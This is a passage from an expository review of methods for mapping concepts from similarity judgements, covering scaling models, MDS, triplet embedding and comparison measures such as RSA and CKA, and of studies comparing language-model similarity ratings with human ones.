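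P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses a logistic curve instead, which makes the arithmetic easier:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two items equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the subject picks the horse over the dog 80% of the time, the horse is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 units above the dog. Thurstone's model puts them 1.19σ apart. The units differ, but the two models usually produce very similar scales.

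Both models assume a single dimension is enough, and three items can test this. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.77, so A should beat C 94% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no placement on a line fits all three results, and the subject may be using more than one property.

Both models also assume independent errors, which is harder to justify for a language model. At a temperature of zero, a language model normally gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. The observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and repeating the question adds no information. Mazurchuk and Anderson (2024), in *Extracting Object Feature Norms from Large Language Models*, used a simpler score. They had a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters compare every pair of items, then subtracted each item's losses from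 its wins. They presented each pair in both orders because they had noticed that the order could affect the answer. A model that consistently ranked a whale above a horse and a horse above a mouse would give them scores of 4, 0 and −4. These scores are finite, but their equal spacing comes from the number of animals in the set, not their sizes.

The scores nevertheless matched human ratings well. On average, their correlation with the ratings was 0.26 higher than that of an older method based on word vectors. Mazurchuk and Anderson suggest also counting circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because their number may indicate how well a scale will match people's ratings.

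A more basic objection to Thurstone's approach is that how easily someone can tell two things apart is not the same as how different they seem. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, note that the two are related only indirectly and in ways nobody fully understands. Asking subjects to rate the difference with a number avoids this problem, but they may convert their impressions into numbers by some unknown rule. Haghiri and colleagues prefer to ask which of two differences is larger, because the answers depend less on any such rule.

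### From distances to positions

One line cannot hold most sets of concepts. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places items in a space with as many dimensions as the data require. The classical version starts from a distance for every pair and works backwards to positions. Take three items with distances of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. The first step is to square the distances and average each row:

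| | A | B | C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5/3 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13/3 |

The second step is double-centring. From each squared distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table (*m*, here 28/9), and multiply by −½:

*g*ᵢⱼ = −½ (*d*ᵢⱼ² − *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + *m*)

The table is symmetric, so *r*ⱼ is also the mean of column *j*. For A and B, this gives −½ (1 − 10/3 − 5/3 + 28/9) = 4/9. The rows of the full result, in ninths, are (16, 4, −20), (4, 1, −5) and (−20, −5, 25).

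The squared distance between two points at positions *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ on a line is *x*ᵢ² + *x*ⱼ² − 2*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. Double-centring removes the first two terms and leaves the product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, with positions measured from the centre of the set. In more dimensions, it leaves the sum of these products over all dimensions.

The third step finds the eigenvectors of the new matrix, which are the independent directions in which the items vary. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures how much the items vary in that direction. Multiplying an eigenvector, scaled to length 1, by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the items' coordinates in that direction. In this example, only one eigenvalue is non-zero. It is 42/9, or about 4.67, and it gives the positions −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3, which reproduce the distances of 1, 2 and 3 exactly. If a second eigenvalue had been non-zero, the map would have needed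 a plane instead of a line.

The method assumes that dissimilarities behave like distances in ordinary space. Suppose A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, but A and C are 3 apart. This is impossible in ordinary space, where A and C could be at most 2 apart. The same calculation now gives eigenvalues of 4.5, 0 and −0.83, and since a negative number has no real square root, no set of positions fits. Software often ignores negative eigenvalues and draws a map anyway, so large negative eigenvalues are worth reporting, especially as human judgements sometimes break the rules of distance.

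Similarity ratings need a further assumption before this method can use them. If a tester subtracts ratings on a 7-point scale from 7 and treats the results as distances, the step from 2 to 3 has to mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Non-metric MDS, the approach that Shepard and Kruskal developed, uses only the order of the dissimilarities. It looks for positions that make a quantity called stress as small as possible:

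stress = Σ (*d*ᵢⱼ − *g*(δᵢⱼ))² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ²

Here δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity the subject reported, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance on the map, and *g* is any function that preserves the order of the reported dissimilarities. The program alternates between finding the best *g* for the current map and moving the points to fit that *g*, until the stress stops falling.

Haghiri and colleagues point out two drawbacks of non-metric MDS. It can stop at a poor map that no small adjustment improves, and it needs a ranking of all the pairs by similarity. They compared it with a method based on triplets, using simulated judgements of 14 colours with some noise added. Given the same amount of information, non-metric MDS mixed up some of the colours, while the triplet method recovered a circle close to the original.

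### What a triplet choice implies

When a subject picks the odd one out of three items, it also picks the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, built a method on this equivalence, called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). Each object gets a list of numbers, none of them negative, which say how strongly it has each of a set of properties. The similarity of two objects is the sum, over all the properties, of the products of their numbers:

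*S*ᵢⱼ = Σ *x*ᵢ*f* *x*ⱼ*f*, summed over every property *f*

The probability that *k* is the odd one out is the probability that the subject pairs *i* with *j*:

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ))

Suppose the two properties are "musical" and "held in the hands", and a violin scores (2, 1), a cello (1, 0) and a hammer (0, 1). The similarity of violin and cello is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, that of violin and hammer is 1, and that of cello and hammer is 0. The exponentials of these similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The hammer is therefore the odd one out with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, the cello with probability 0.24 and the violin with probability 0.09.

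The program searches for the numbers that maximize the probability of the observed choices, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers. The penalty pushes unnecessary numbers towards zero. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions for 1,854 objects and kept 49 after fitting almost 1.5 million human choices. Eleven more runs from different random starting points gave between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions from one run had a counterpart in another that correlated at 0.8 or more, so most dimensions were reproducible but some depended on the starting point.

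SPoSE doesn't require similarity to behave like a distance. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances in the choice rule, and the results were slightly worse. But the method assumes that the similarity of two objects stays the same whatever the third object is. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third item is a table but not when it is wine. The choice rule allows for this, because wine is also similar to milk and a table is not. But the model can't represent a third object changing which properties count, as it would if seeing a lipstick made a subject pay more attention to the redness of the tomato.

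Other triplet tasks name one item as an anchor: is a violin more like a cello or a hammer? Ordinal embedding looks for positions that put the chosen item closer to the anchor than the rejected one in as many triplets as possible. No map satisfies every answer when some answers contradict each other, so many algorithms also use a choice rule. For anchor *i*, stochastic triplet embedding uses

P(*j* over *k*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²) / (exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²) + exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²))

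and the crowd-kernel method uses

P(*j* over *k*) = (μ + *d*ᵢₖ²) / (2μ + *d*ᵢⱼ² + *d*ᵢₖ²)

where μ is a constant that the researcher sets. The two rules make different assumptions about noise. If the squared distances to *j* and *k* are 1 and 3, the first rule predicts that the subject will choose *j* 88% of the time. The second, with μ = 1, predicts 67%. Doubling every distance on the map raises the first figure to more than 99.9% and the second only to 72%. However large the map, the crowd-kernel figure for this pair of distances never exceeds 75%, which may be a poor description of a language model that gives the same answer every time.

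*Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) compared ten algorithms on data with known true positions. With plenty of triplets, the crowd-kernel method was one of the two weakest on most datasets. Soft ordinal embedding, which penalises only triplets that the map violates or barely satisfies, did best when there was little noise.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used the crowd-kernel method to map the concepts of 77 models and compared the results with a human map made with SPoSE. To check that the difference in method did not affect the comparison, they applied both methods to the same human judgements of 77 concepts and got almost identical maps, with an agreement of 0.99 out of 1. This suggests that the choice of method makes little difference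 for the human data, but the check did not cover the models' answers, which may have a different pattern of errors.

### How many judgements a map needs

With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 possible anchored triplets, which for 128 concepts is just over a million. Far fewer are enough if the map has few dimensions, because the answers constrain one another. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a limit on how much worse a fitted map can be than the true one at predicting new answers. For *n* items in *d* dimensions and a sample of |*S*| triplets, the main term of the limit is proportional to

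√(*d* · *n* · log *n* / |*S*|)

The number of triplets must therefore grow in proportion to *d* · *n* · log *n*, and halving the limit requires four times as many triplets. One way to understand the formula is that a map has *n* · *d* coordinates, specifying each one takes roughly log *n* bits, and a choice between two options provides at most one bit.

The proof assumes that the tester draws the triplets at random and that the errors are independent. A model that tends to choose the first option listed makes errors that share a cause, and asking more questions in the same format will not average them out. Randomizing the order of the options turns some of this bias into random noise.

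The formula gives the rate of growth but not the exact number, so researchers have used simulations to find workable amounts. Haghiri and colleagues recommend starting with one or two times *n* · *d* · log₂ *n*. For 15 items in two dimensions, the lower amount is about 120 triplets, while non-metric MDS would need about 700 to put all the pairs in order. For 50 items, the figures are about 570 and 12,570. They also found that choosing triplets at random worked better than every more elaborate strategy they tried.

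In the simulations by Vankadara and colleagues, which had no noise, twice *n* · *d* · log *n* triplets were enough for a good map. With fewer than half of *n* · *d* · log *n*, no algorithm recovered the true positions better than a random map on most datasets. Some algorithms still satisfied nearly all the triplets they had been given, so when triplets are sparse, a good fit to them is little evidence that the map is accurate. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, also from 2019, supports the rate of growth. In its simulations, accuracy stayed about constant as the number of items grew, provided the number of triplets grew as 3*n* · log₂ *n*.

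Studdiford and colleagues used 128 concepts (*n*) and 30 dimensions (*d*), and calculated that they needed at least 26,900 judgements from each model. Their formula is *n* · *d* · log₂ *n*, which gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880. (The small 2 after the formula in their text marks a footnote. Squaring the logarithm would give 188,160.) The theory leaves room for different calculations, and their appendix gets 31,288 by using 29 dimensions, a base-10 logarithm and a multiplier of 4.

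Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 judgements from each model and set aside 20% to check the fit, which left 28,000 to draw the map. That is just above the basic figure and about half of what Haghiri and colleagues would regard as the upper end of a starting range. Studdiford and colleagues also drew maps for two of the models from 1.2 million judgements of all 1,854 objects. The match between the 128 concepts and the human map changed little for the smaller model and showed no detectable change for the larger one. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements of the same 1,854 objects and fitted 66 dimensions.

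*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends a variant of SPoSE when the budget allows for only a few triplets. This variant accounts for uncertainty by estimating how variable each object's numbers are, as well as their averages.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

Researchers have to choose how many dimensions the map should have, and every later result depends on that choice. Too few dimensions force different properties together, while a map with too many can fit noise. Studdiford and colleagues used 30 because that many were needed to explain at least 95% of the variation in the human map. Using the same number for the models makes the maps easier to compare, but it assumes that a model's concepts need no more dimensions than people's do. They also fitted maps with 20 to 30 dimensions for three models, and accuracy on the judgements they had set aside hardly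 changed.

To choose the number of dimensions, researchers usually fit maps with one dimension, two dimensions and so on to part of the data, then count how often each map mispredicts the remaining answers. Adding a useful dimension lowers this error rate, while adding one that only fits noise leaves it unchanged or raises it.

Haghiri and colleagues tried this with 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph. Three participants each answered 6,000 triplet questions. Adding a second dimension clearly reduced the error, but further dimensions mostly made little difference. The best method got about 15% of the unseen answers wrong.

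To find out how much of this error was unavoidable, Haghiri and colleagues asked the participants 2,000 questions three times each. The participants were inconsistent on 9% to 11% of them, and the researchers concluded that no map could get the error below about 10%. By their own reasoning the minimum should be lower, because a map will still match about half of the answers that a person gives at random. A minimum of 5% to 7% seems more likely, in which case a better map could reduce the error further than they suggest.

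Zheng and colleagues measured the ceiling more directly by asking at least 20 people to judge each of several hundred triplets. Always predicting the most popular answer would have been right 67.3% of the time. Their map was right 63.7% of the time, close to that ceiling and well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The same approach works when the data are similarities instead of choices. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) hide some entries of a similarity matrix, fit the rest and choose the number of dimensions that best predicts the hidden ones. In simulations, this recovered the true number more accurately than two older rules based only on eigenvalue sizes. Their datasets, which ranged from animal similarity ratings to brain recordings, needed between 2 and 268 dimensions.

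### Counting words instead of fitting positions

Testers can also build a similarity matrix by counting which words a model connects with which. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this in two ways, with 5,000 nouns and eight models. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. After 313 such trials, every other noun had appeared with the cue once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to the cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. Both tasks give a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. An invented example with three cues and ten responses each might look like this:

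| Cue | "music" | "wood" | "nail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| cello | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The similarity of two cues is the cosine of the angle between their rows. For rows **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² · √Σ *b*ⱼ²)

With counts, the cosine runs from 0 for rows with no responses in common to 1 for rows with the same proportions. Here it is 0.98 for violin and cello and 0.39 for violin and hammer. The 0.39 comes entirely from "wood", which is a common response to all three cues and so does little to distinguish them. To reduce the influence of such words, Schiekiera and colleagues replaced each count with its positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

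PPMI(*i*, *j*) = max(0, log [P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) · P(*j*))])

P(*i*, *j*) is the share of all responses that fall in row *i* and column *j*, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the shares for the whole row and the whole column. The ratio P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*)) compares how often a response follows a cue with how often it would if the two were unrelated. For violin and "wood" the ratio is (4/30) / (10/30 × 12/30) = 1, and its logarithm is 0. For cello and "wood" the ratio is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and is replaced with 0. With "wood" at 0 in both rows, the similarity of violin and cello rises to 1, and that of violin and hammer falls to 0.

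This removes noise, but it also discards the information that violins and hammers are both partly made of wood. Adding new cues also changes the similarities between existing ones, because it changes the column totals. Schiekiera and colleagues used the raw counts when they tested how well their data predicted results for held-back words, so that those words could not influence the others through the totals.

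Counting is based on the assumption that two words are alike if they lead to the same responses. This is different from one word being chosen in response to the other. For example, "violin" might often lead to "bow" even though the two words have quite different associations. The forced-choice version also depends on which candidates appear together, since the model has to pick two words even if none of the 16 is related to the cue.

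Forced-choice responses all come from the same 5,000 nouns, whereas in free association the models could produce any word, and one model produced 32,203 different words. Most cells in the free-association table are therefore empty, and the cosine between two cues may depend on only a few shared words.

### Comparing two maps

A researcher cannot directly compare the coordinates of a model's map with those of a map for people or another model, because the direction and scale of a fitted map are often arbitrary. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by listing the similarity of every pair of concepts in each system, in the same order, and calculating the correlation between the two lists.

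In the MDS example, the human distances between the three items are 1, 2 and 3. If a model places the items at −1, 0 and 1, its distances are 1 (A to B), 1 (B to C) and 2 (A to C), and their correlation with the human distances is 0.87. The correlation would be the same if the model's map were twice as large, or if every distance were longer by the same amount. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which also ignores the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

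RSA can mislead if all the items in one system share a strong common component. The hidden states of language models tend to point in roughly the same direction, which makes every cosine high. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average over the whole vocabulary before calculating cosines. This is reasonable, but it makes the similarity of two words depend partly on which other words are in the vocabulary.

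Procrustes analysis compares positions. It shifts, rotates and resizes one map until its points are as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The score that Studdiford and colleagues use is

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared distances that remain) / (sum of squared distances of the human points from their centre)

In the example, the best fit stretches the model's positions to −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The remaining squared distances add up to 0.17, compared with the human total of 4.67, so *R*² is 0.96. Fitting can inflate the score. With 30 dimensions and only 128 items, a rotation can match part of any map, so even unrelated maps score above zero. A researcher can estimate this chance level by shuffling the names of the items on one map and fitting it again. RSA doesn't fit anything, so its average score for shuffled maps is close to zero.

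Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the double-centred matrices from classical MDS. If **G** is the matrix for one system and **H** the matrix for the other, the common linear version is their cosine, taken over all the cells:

CKA = Σ *g*ᵢⱼ*h*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *g*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ *h*ᵢⱼ²)

In the example, CKA is also 0.96. CKA and Procrustes *R*² always agree when both maps are lines, but they can differ in more dimensions because CKA gives more weight to the directions in which the items vary most. Two maps that both separate animals from tools can have a high CKA even if they arrange the animals quite differently. Shifting, rotating or resizing a whole map leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction usually changes it, so Studdiford and colleagues' description of CKA as unaffected by linear transformations is too broad.

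The same pair of maps can score 0.87 on one measure and 0.96 on another, so scores from studies that used different measures cannot be compared. The choice of measure matters less for ranking models. Across the models that Studdiford and colleagues compared, scores on the three measures correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99.

All three measures summarise the whole map, so they can hide local differences. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore also find each word's *k* nearest neighbours in each system and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If the five nearest neighbours of "violin" in one system are "cello", "viola", "flute", "piano" and "guitar", and three of these are also among the five nearest in the other, the overlap is 0.6. This measure ignores everything outside the neighbourhood.

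These scores don't show which properties two systems share. Mahner and colleagues note that a dog may be closer to a cow than to a car because both are animals, because both are natural, or because of their shape. A researcher can use RSA to test one property at a time by correlating the observed similarities with those that the property alone would produce. But the other properties then act as noise, and RSA often misses a property that contributes little to the overall pattern. Mahner and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which properties had produced the similarities. They first split the similarity matrix into separate dimensions, then tested each property against the dimension that matched it best. This method detected the true properties at noise levels where RSA missed them.

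## Experiments with similarity ratings

The most direct way to fill a similarity matrix is to ask for a rating of every pair. A set of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so people tire quickly, but a language model can rate a million. The model's ratings are harder to interpret, because models learn from text in which people describe what resembles what, and a model might produce human-like ratings by repeating those descriptions.

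### Colours, notes and flavours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of items from six sensory domains. The models received only text, so colours appeared as hex codes, which web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). Notes appeared as frequencies in hertz, loudness as decibels and consonants as phonetic symbols, while flavours and instruments appeared by name. Each prompt explained the task, gave three pairs with their human ratings as examples, and asked the model to rate a new pair from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

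| Domain | Items | Human data | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes over two octaves | New ratings from 55 people | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | Published confusions | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | Ratings published in 1954 | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 spoken consonants | New ratings from 64 people | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Published confusions | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
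| Timbre | 12 instruments | Ratings from five publications | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

The data for loudness and taste record how often people mistook one item for another. If *p*ₓᵧ is the share of trials in which people identified *x* as *y*, the similarity is

*s*ₓᵧ = √(*p*ₓᵧ *p*ᵧₓ / (*p*ₓₓ *p*ᵧᵧ))

Suppose people call sugar "artificial sweetener" 30% of the time, make the opposite mistake 20% of the time, and identify each correctly 60% of the time. The similarity is then √(0.06 / 0.36) = 0.41.

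MDS on GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. The pitch ratings fell as notes got further apart but jumped at 12 semitones, an octave, where one note has twice the frequency of the other. Western listeners also hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. MDS on GPT-3's pitch ratings produced a spiral with one turn per octave. Before fitting the spiral, the researchers averaged the ratings of all pairs separated by the same interval. The averaging accounts for some of the spiral's regularity, but it could not have created the jump at the octave.

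For the two new datasets, Marjieh and colleagues estimated how well ratings from a second, equally large group of people would correlate with the first group's ratings. The estimates were 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, so GPT-4 came close to human performance on both. Noise in the human ratings partly explains its modest score on consonants.

### What the models could have repeated

Because the researchers collected new data, we can rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the models had memorised the human ratings. The models could still have drawn on music theory. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it cited the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons with a frequency ratio of 2:1, so it had access to the textbook fact that this ratio is an octave.

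A model might also look up frequencies in one of the many tables of notes online. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency by a tenth of a semitone. Middle C, for example, went from 261.6 Hz to about 263.1 Hz, which is not in any standard table. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings rose slightly, to 0.95. This rules out exact lookup, though a model could still round each frequency to the nearest note.

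A model could use hex codes, which list amounts of red, green and blue, to calculate how far apart two colours are, so the researchers replaced the codes with colour names such as "bitter lime". The correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. It was 0.77 with images of the colours, in a version of the task that included no example ratings, and 0.53 with lists of words that 17 people associated with each colour. Arithmetic on the codes is therefore unnecessary, and colour names worked about as well as images.

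Even with these controls, the models may have learned colour similarity entirely from human writing, and Marjieh and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They present the correlations as a lower bound on the amount of perceptual information in language. For that purpose, it matters little whether a model learned the colour wheel from explicit descriptions or from millions of incidental remarks about colours. The distinction matters more for determining whether the model has a representation of colour that it uses in other tasks.

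In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found a colour circle in the hidden states of small open-weight models as they processed prompts about one colour at a time. This is some evidence that the arrangement does not depend on being asked for a comparison. They also cite a mathematical argument that such shapes arise from the statistics of which words occur together. If so, a model could learn the circle without reading any sentence that describes it.

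The loudness result is the least convincing of the six. The loudness prompt in the 2023 preprint by Marjieh and colleagues includes example ratings of 1.00 for two tones of the same level, 0.51 for tones 1 decibel apart and 0.35 for tones 1.5 decibels apart. The formula exp(−0.7 × difference in decibels) gives 1.00, 0.50 and 0.35. A model could have continued this pattern by treating decibels as plain numbers, with no knowledge of hearing. The published paper reports controls for the choice of examples, but other examples from the same data would probably show a similar curve. The three domains with numerical labels also have the three highest correlations of the six.

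In a separate task, GPT-4 chose names for 330 colours from a list of 15. When prompted in Russian, it divided blue into a darker and a lighter category, as Russian speakers do, although the hex codes were the same as in the English prompt. When the researchers replaced the hex codes with coordinates from other colour systems, its names became less human-like, but its similarity ratings remained close to people's. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that naming relies heavily on web pages, where hex codes are common, which would mean that the two tasks draw on different parts of what the model has learned.

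### Numbers as quantities and as digits

The sensory studies test whether models reproduce a structure psychologists already knew. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, instead used ratings to look for a structure that differs from the human one. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt did not specify what kind of similarity to consider. All the models encode each of these numbers as a single token, so differences in how they split up digits could not affect the results. The main run used a temperature of zero. Ratings from a second run at 0.7 correlated with those from the main run at 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the model.

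The researchers compared the ratings with two distances. The numerical distance between *x* and *y* is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

which for positive numbers equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (The researchers added a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for zero.) It reflects the finding that people represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. The edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn one string into the other.

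The two distances usually point the same way, but not always. Compare 785 with 685 and with 791:

| Pair | Edit distance | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.008 |

The number 791 is far closer in value to 785 than 685 is, but 685 has the smaller edit distance when the numbers are treated as strings of digits, because it differs from 785 in only one digit. To combine the two distances, the researchers first divided each by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1. This gives 685 a similarity to 785 of 0.67 by edit distance and 0.87 by numerical distance, while 791 has similarities of 0.33 and 0.99. In a simple weighted average of the two measures, 685 is more similar to 785 when edit distance has a weight above about 26%.

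Marjieh and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained. They also repeated the task with the numbers written as int(785) or str(785), which is how programmers mark a value as an integer or a string of characters. The table gives averages over the six models. Its last column is the gain from adding edit distance to numerical distance.

| Format | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both | Gain from edit distance |
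|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Marked as integer | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Marked as string | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Labelling the numbers in the prompt shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but edit distance still helped to explain the ratings when the numbers were labelled as integers. Using the word "close" instead of "similar" also made GPT-4o's ratings depend more on numerical distance, but shared digits still affected them.

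The models are unlikely to have copied this pattern from human writing about similarity, since hardly anyone writes about how alike 785 and 685 are. The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on familiar numbers by having three models rate numbers written in base 4 and base 8. The edit distance effect remained, and in two of the models it became stronger relative to numerical distance. In base 4, edit distance alone explained 43% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and numerical distance 30%. In base 10, edit distance explained 36% and numerical distance 43%.

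Asking the model directly how it compares numbers would probably not have revealed the effect of shared digits. A model can answer by describing subtraction or ratios, which its training text explains at length, and nobody would think to ask about shared digits unless they already suspected an effect. With a million ratings, the researchers could see the pattern as stripes in the similarity matrix and then measure it.

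To find out whether the mixture affects decisions, they asked the models to choose which of two test tubes had a concentration of a compound more similar to the one needed. In one problem, the target was 785 parts per million and the tubes were at 685 and 791. Across 6,474 problems with three-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11.4% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.4%.

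Marjieh and colleagues attribute these errors to the influence of the digits, but the ratings do not predict which models make them. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in those of Llama 3.1 70B, yet Llama made hundreds of times as many errors. Shared digits apparently affect GPT-4o's answers when the question is open but not when it is clearly about quantity. The smallest model's error rate on long numbers is also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Problems in which both distances favour the same tube would help to distinguish errors caused by similar digits from ordinary mistakes.

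The study also has no human ratings of the same pairs. People asked how similar 785 and 685 are, with no further instruction, might also rate them as more similar because they share digits. The mixture is clear in the models' ratings, but it is less certain how much this distinguishes the models from people. None of the six was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and Marjieh and colleagues expect that such models might produce their ratings quite differently.

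### Models and people as raters of words

An average human rating hides how much people disagree, and a model that matches the average may not behave like any individual. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) examined both problems in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their method, Turing RSA, a model repeatedly plays a participant in a rating experiment. They used 67 nouns, such as "cow", "hammer" and "banana". Eight people had rated how related the two words were in each of the 2,211 possible pairs. Each model rated the same pairs from 0 to 100 as 24 simulated participants, whose prompts differed in the name they assigned, such as "Ms. Olson", and in the order of the pairs.

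GPT-4o's average ratings correlated 0.74 with the human average, and 0.76 without the names. The correlation was 0.70 for GPT-4, 0.66 for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and 0.46 for GPT-3.5. To check the sceptical reading, the study also tested GloVe, which assigns each word a list of numbers based on which words occur near it in text. GloVe doesn't answer questions, but its similarities still correlated 0.64 with the human ratings. It did slightly better than GPT-4o on pairs within a category, such as two animals (0.80 against 0.78), while GPT-4o did better on pairs from different categories (0.60 against 0.49).

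For much of this word set, simple statistics about word use predict human ratings about as well as GPT-4o does. This supports the view that the text contains the relevant information, and leaves less for a richer account of GPT-4o's concepts to explain. Even the best models treated most pairs from different categories as almost completely unrelated, whereas people made finer distinctions.

The conclusion also held with images. Ogg and colleagues showed GPT-4o photographs of 55 of the objects and compared its ratings with similarities from a SPoSE map of people's odd-one-out choices. The correlation was 0.61. It rose to 0.65 when the model first described each photograph and then rated the descriptions, and to 0.69 when it rated the words without pictures. The correlation for GloVe was 0.68.

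The human raters agreed only moderately, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from 0.36 to 0.65 and a median of 0.50. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give identical ratings, was 0.49. Runs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with each other far more closely, even with different names in the prompt. The models whose runs varied about as much as people did, such as an early Gemma model, matched the average human ratings less well. Raising the temperature changed how consistent the runs were but hardly affected how well they matched people. In a joint map of all the raters, each model's runs occupied their own region and generally did not overlap with the people. Running one model 24 times is therefore closer to testing one participant repeatedly than to testing 24 participants.

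Ogg and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's correlation with the human average is higher than the correlation between any two people. This comparison flatters the model, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters, whose ratings correlate at *r*, is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With eight raters and a correlation of 0.50, *R* is 0.89, so ratings from a second group of eight people should correlate at about 0.89 with those from the first, well above GPT-4o's 0.76. The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight people, but it suggests that the model was missing something people share.

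Researchers can also build a similarity structure without asking for similarity ratings. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses ratings of 766 words on ten properties, given by 20 people and five models, to calculate how alike two words are. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 all came closer to the human structure than GPT-3.5 did. Because neither the people nor the models compared words with each other, the models could not have produced the structure by repeating claims that two things are alike. They could still have learned about each property from text.

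### A perceptual space for rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types, to find out which properties a model and people have in common. Several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of rocks from 1 to 9. For GPT-4o, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. They then used non-metric MDS to map the rocks in eight dimensions and rotated each model's map to fit an eight-dimensional map based on human ratings.

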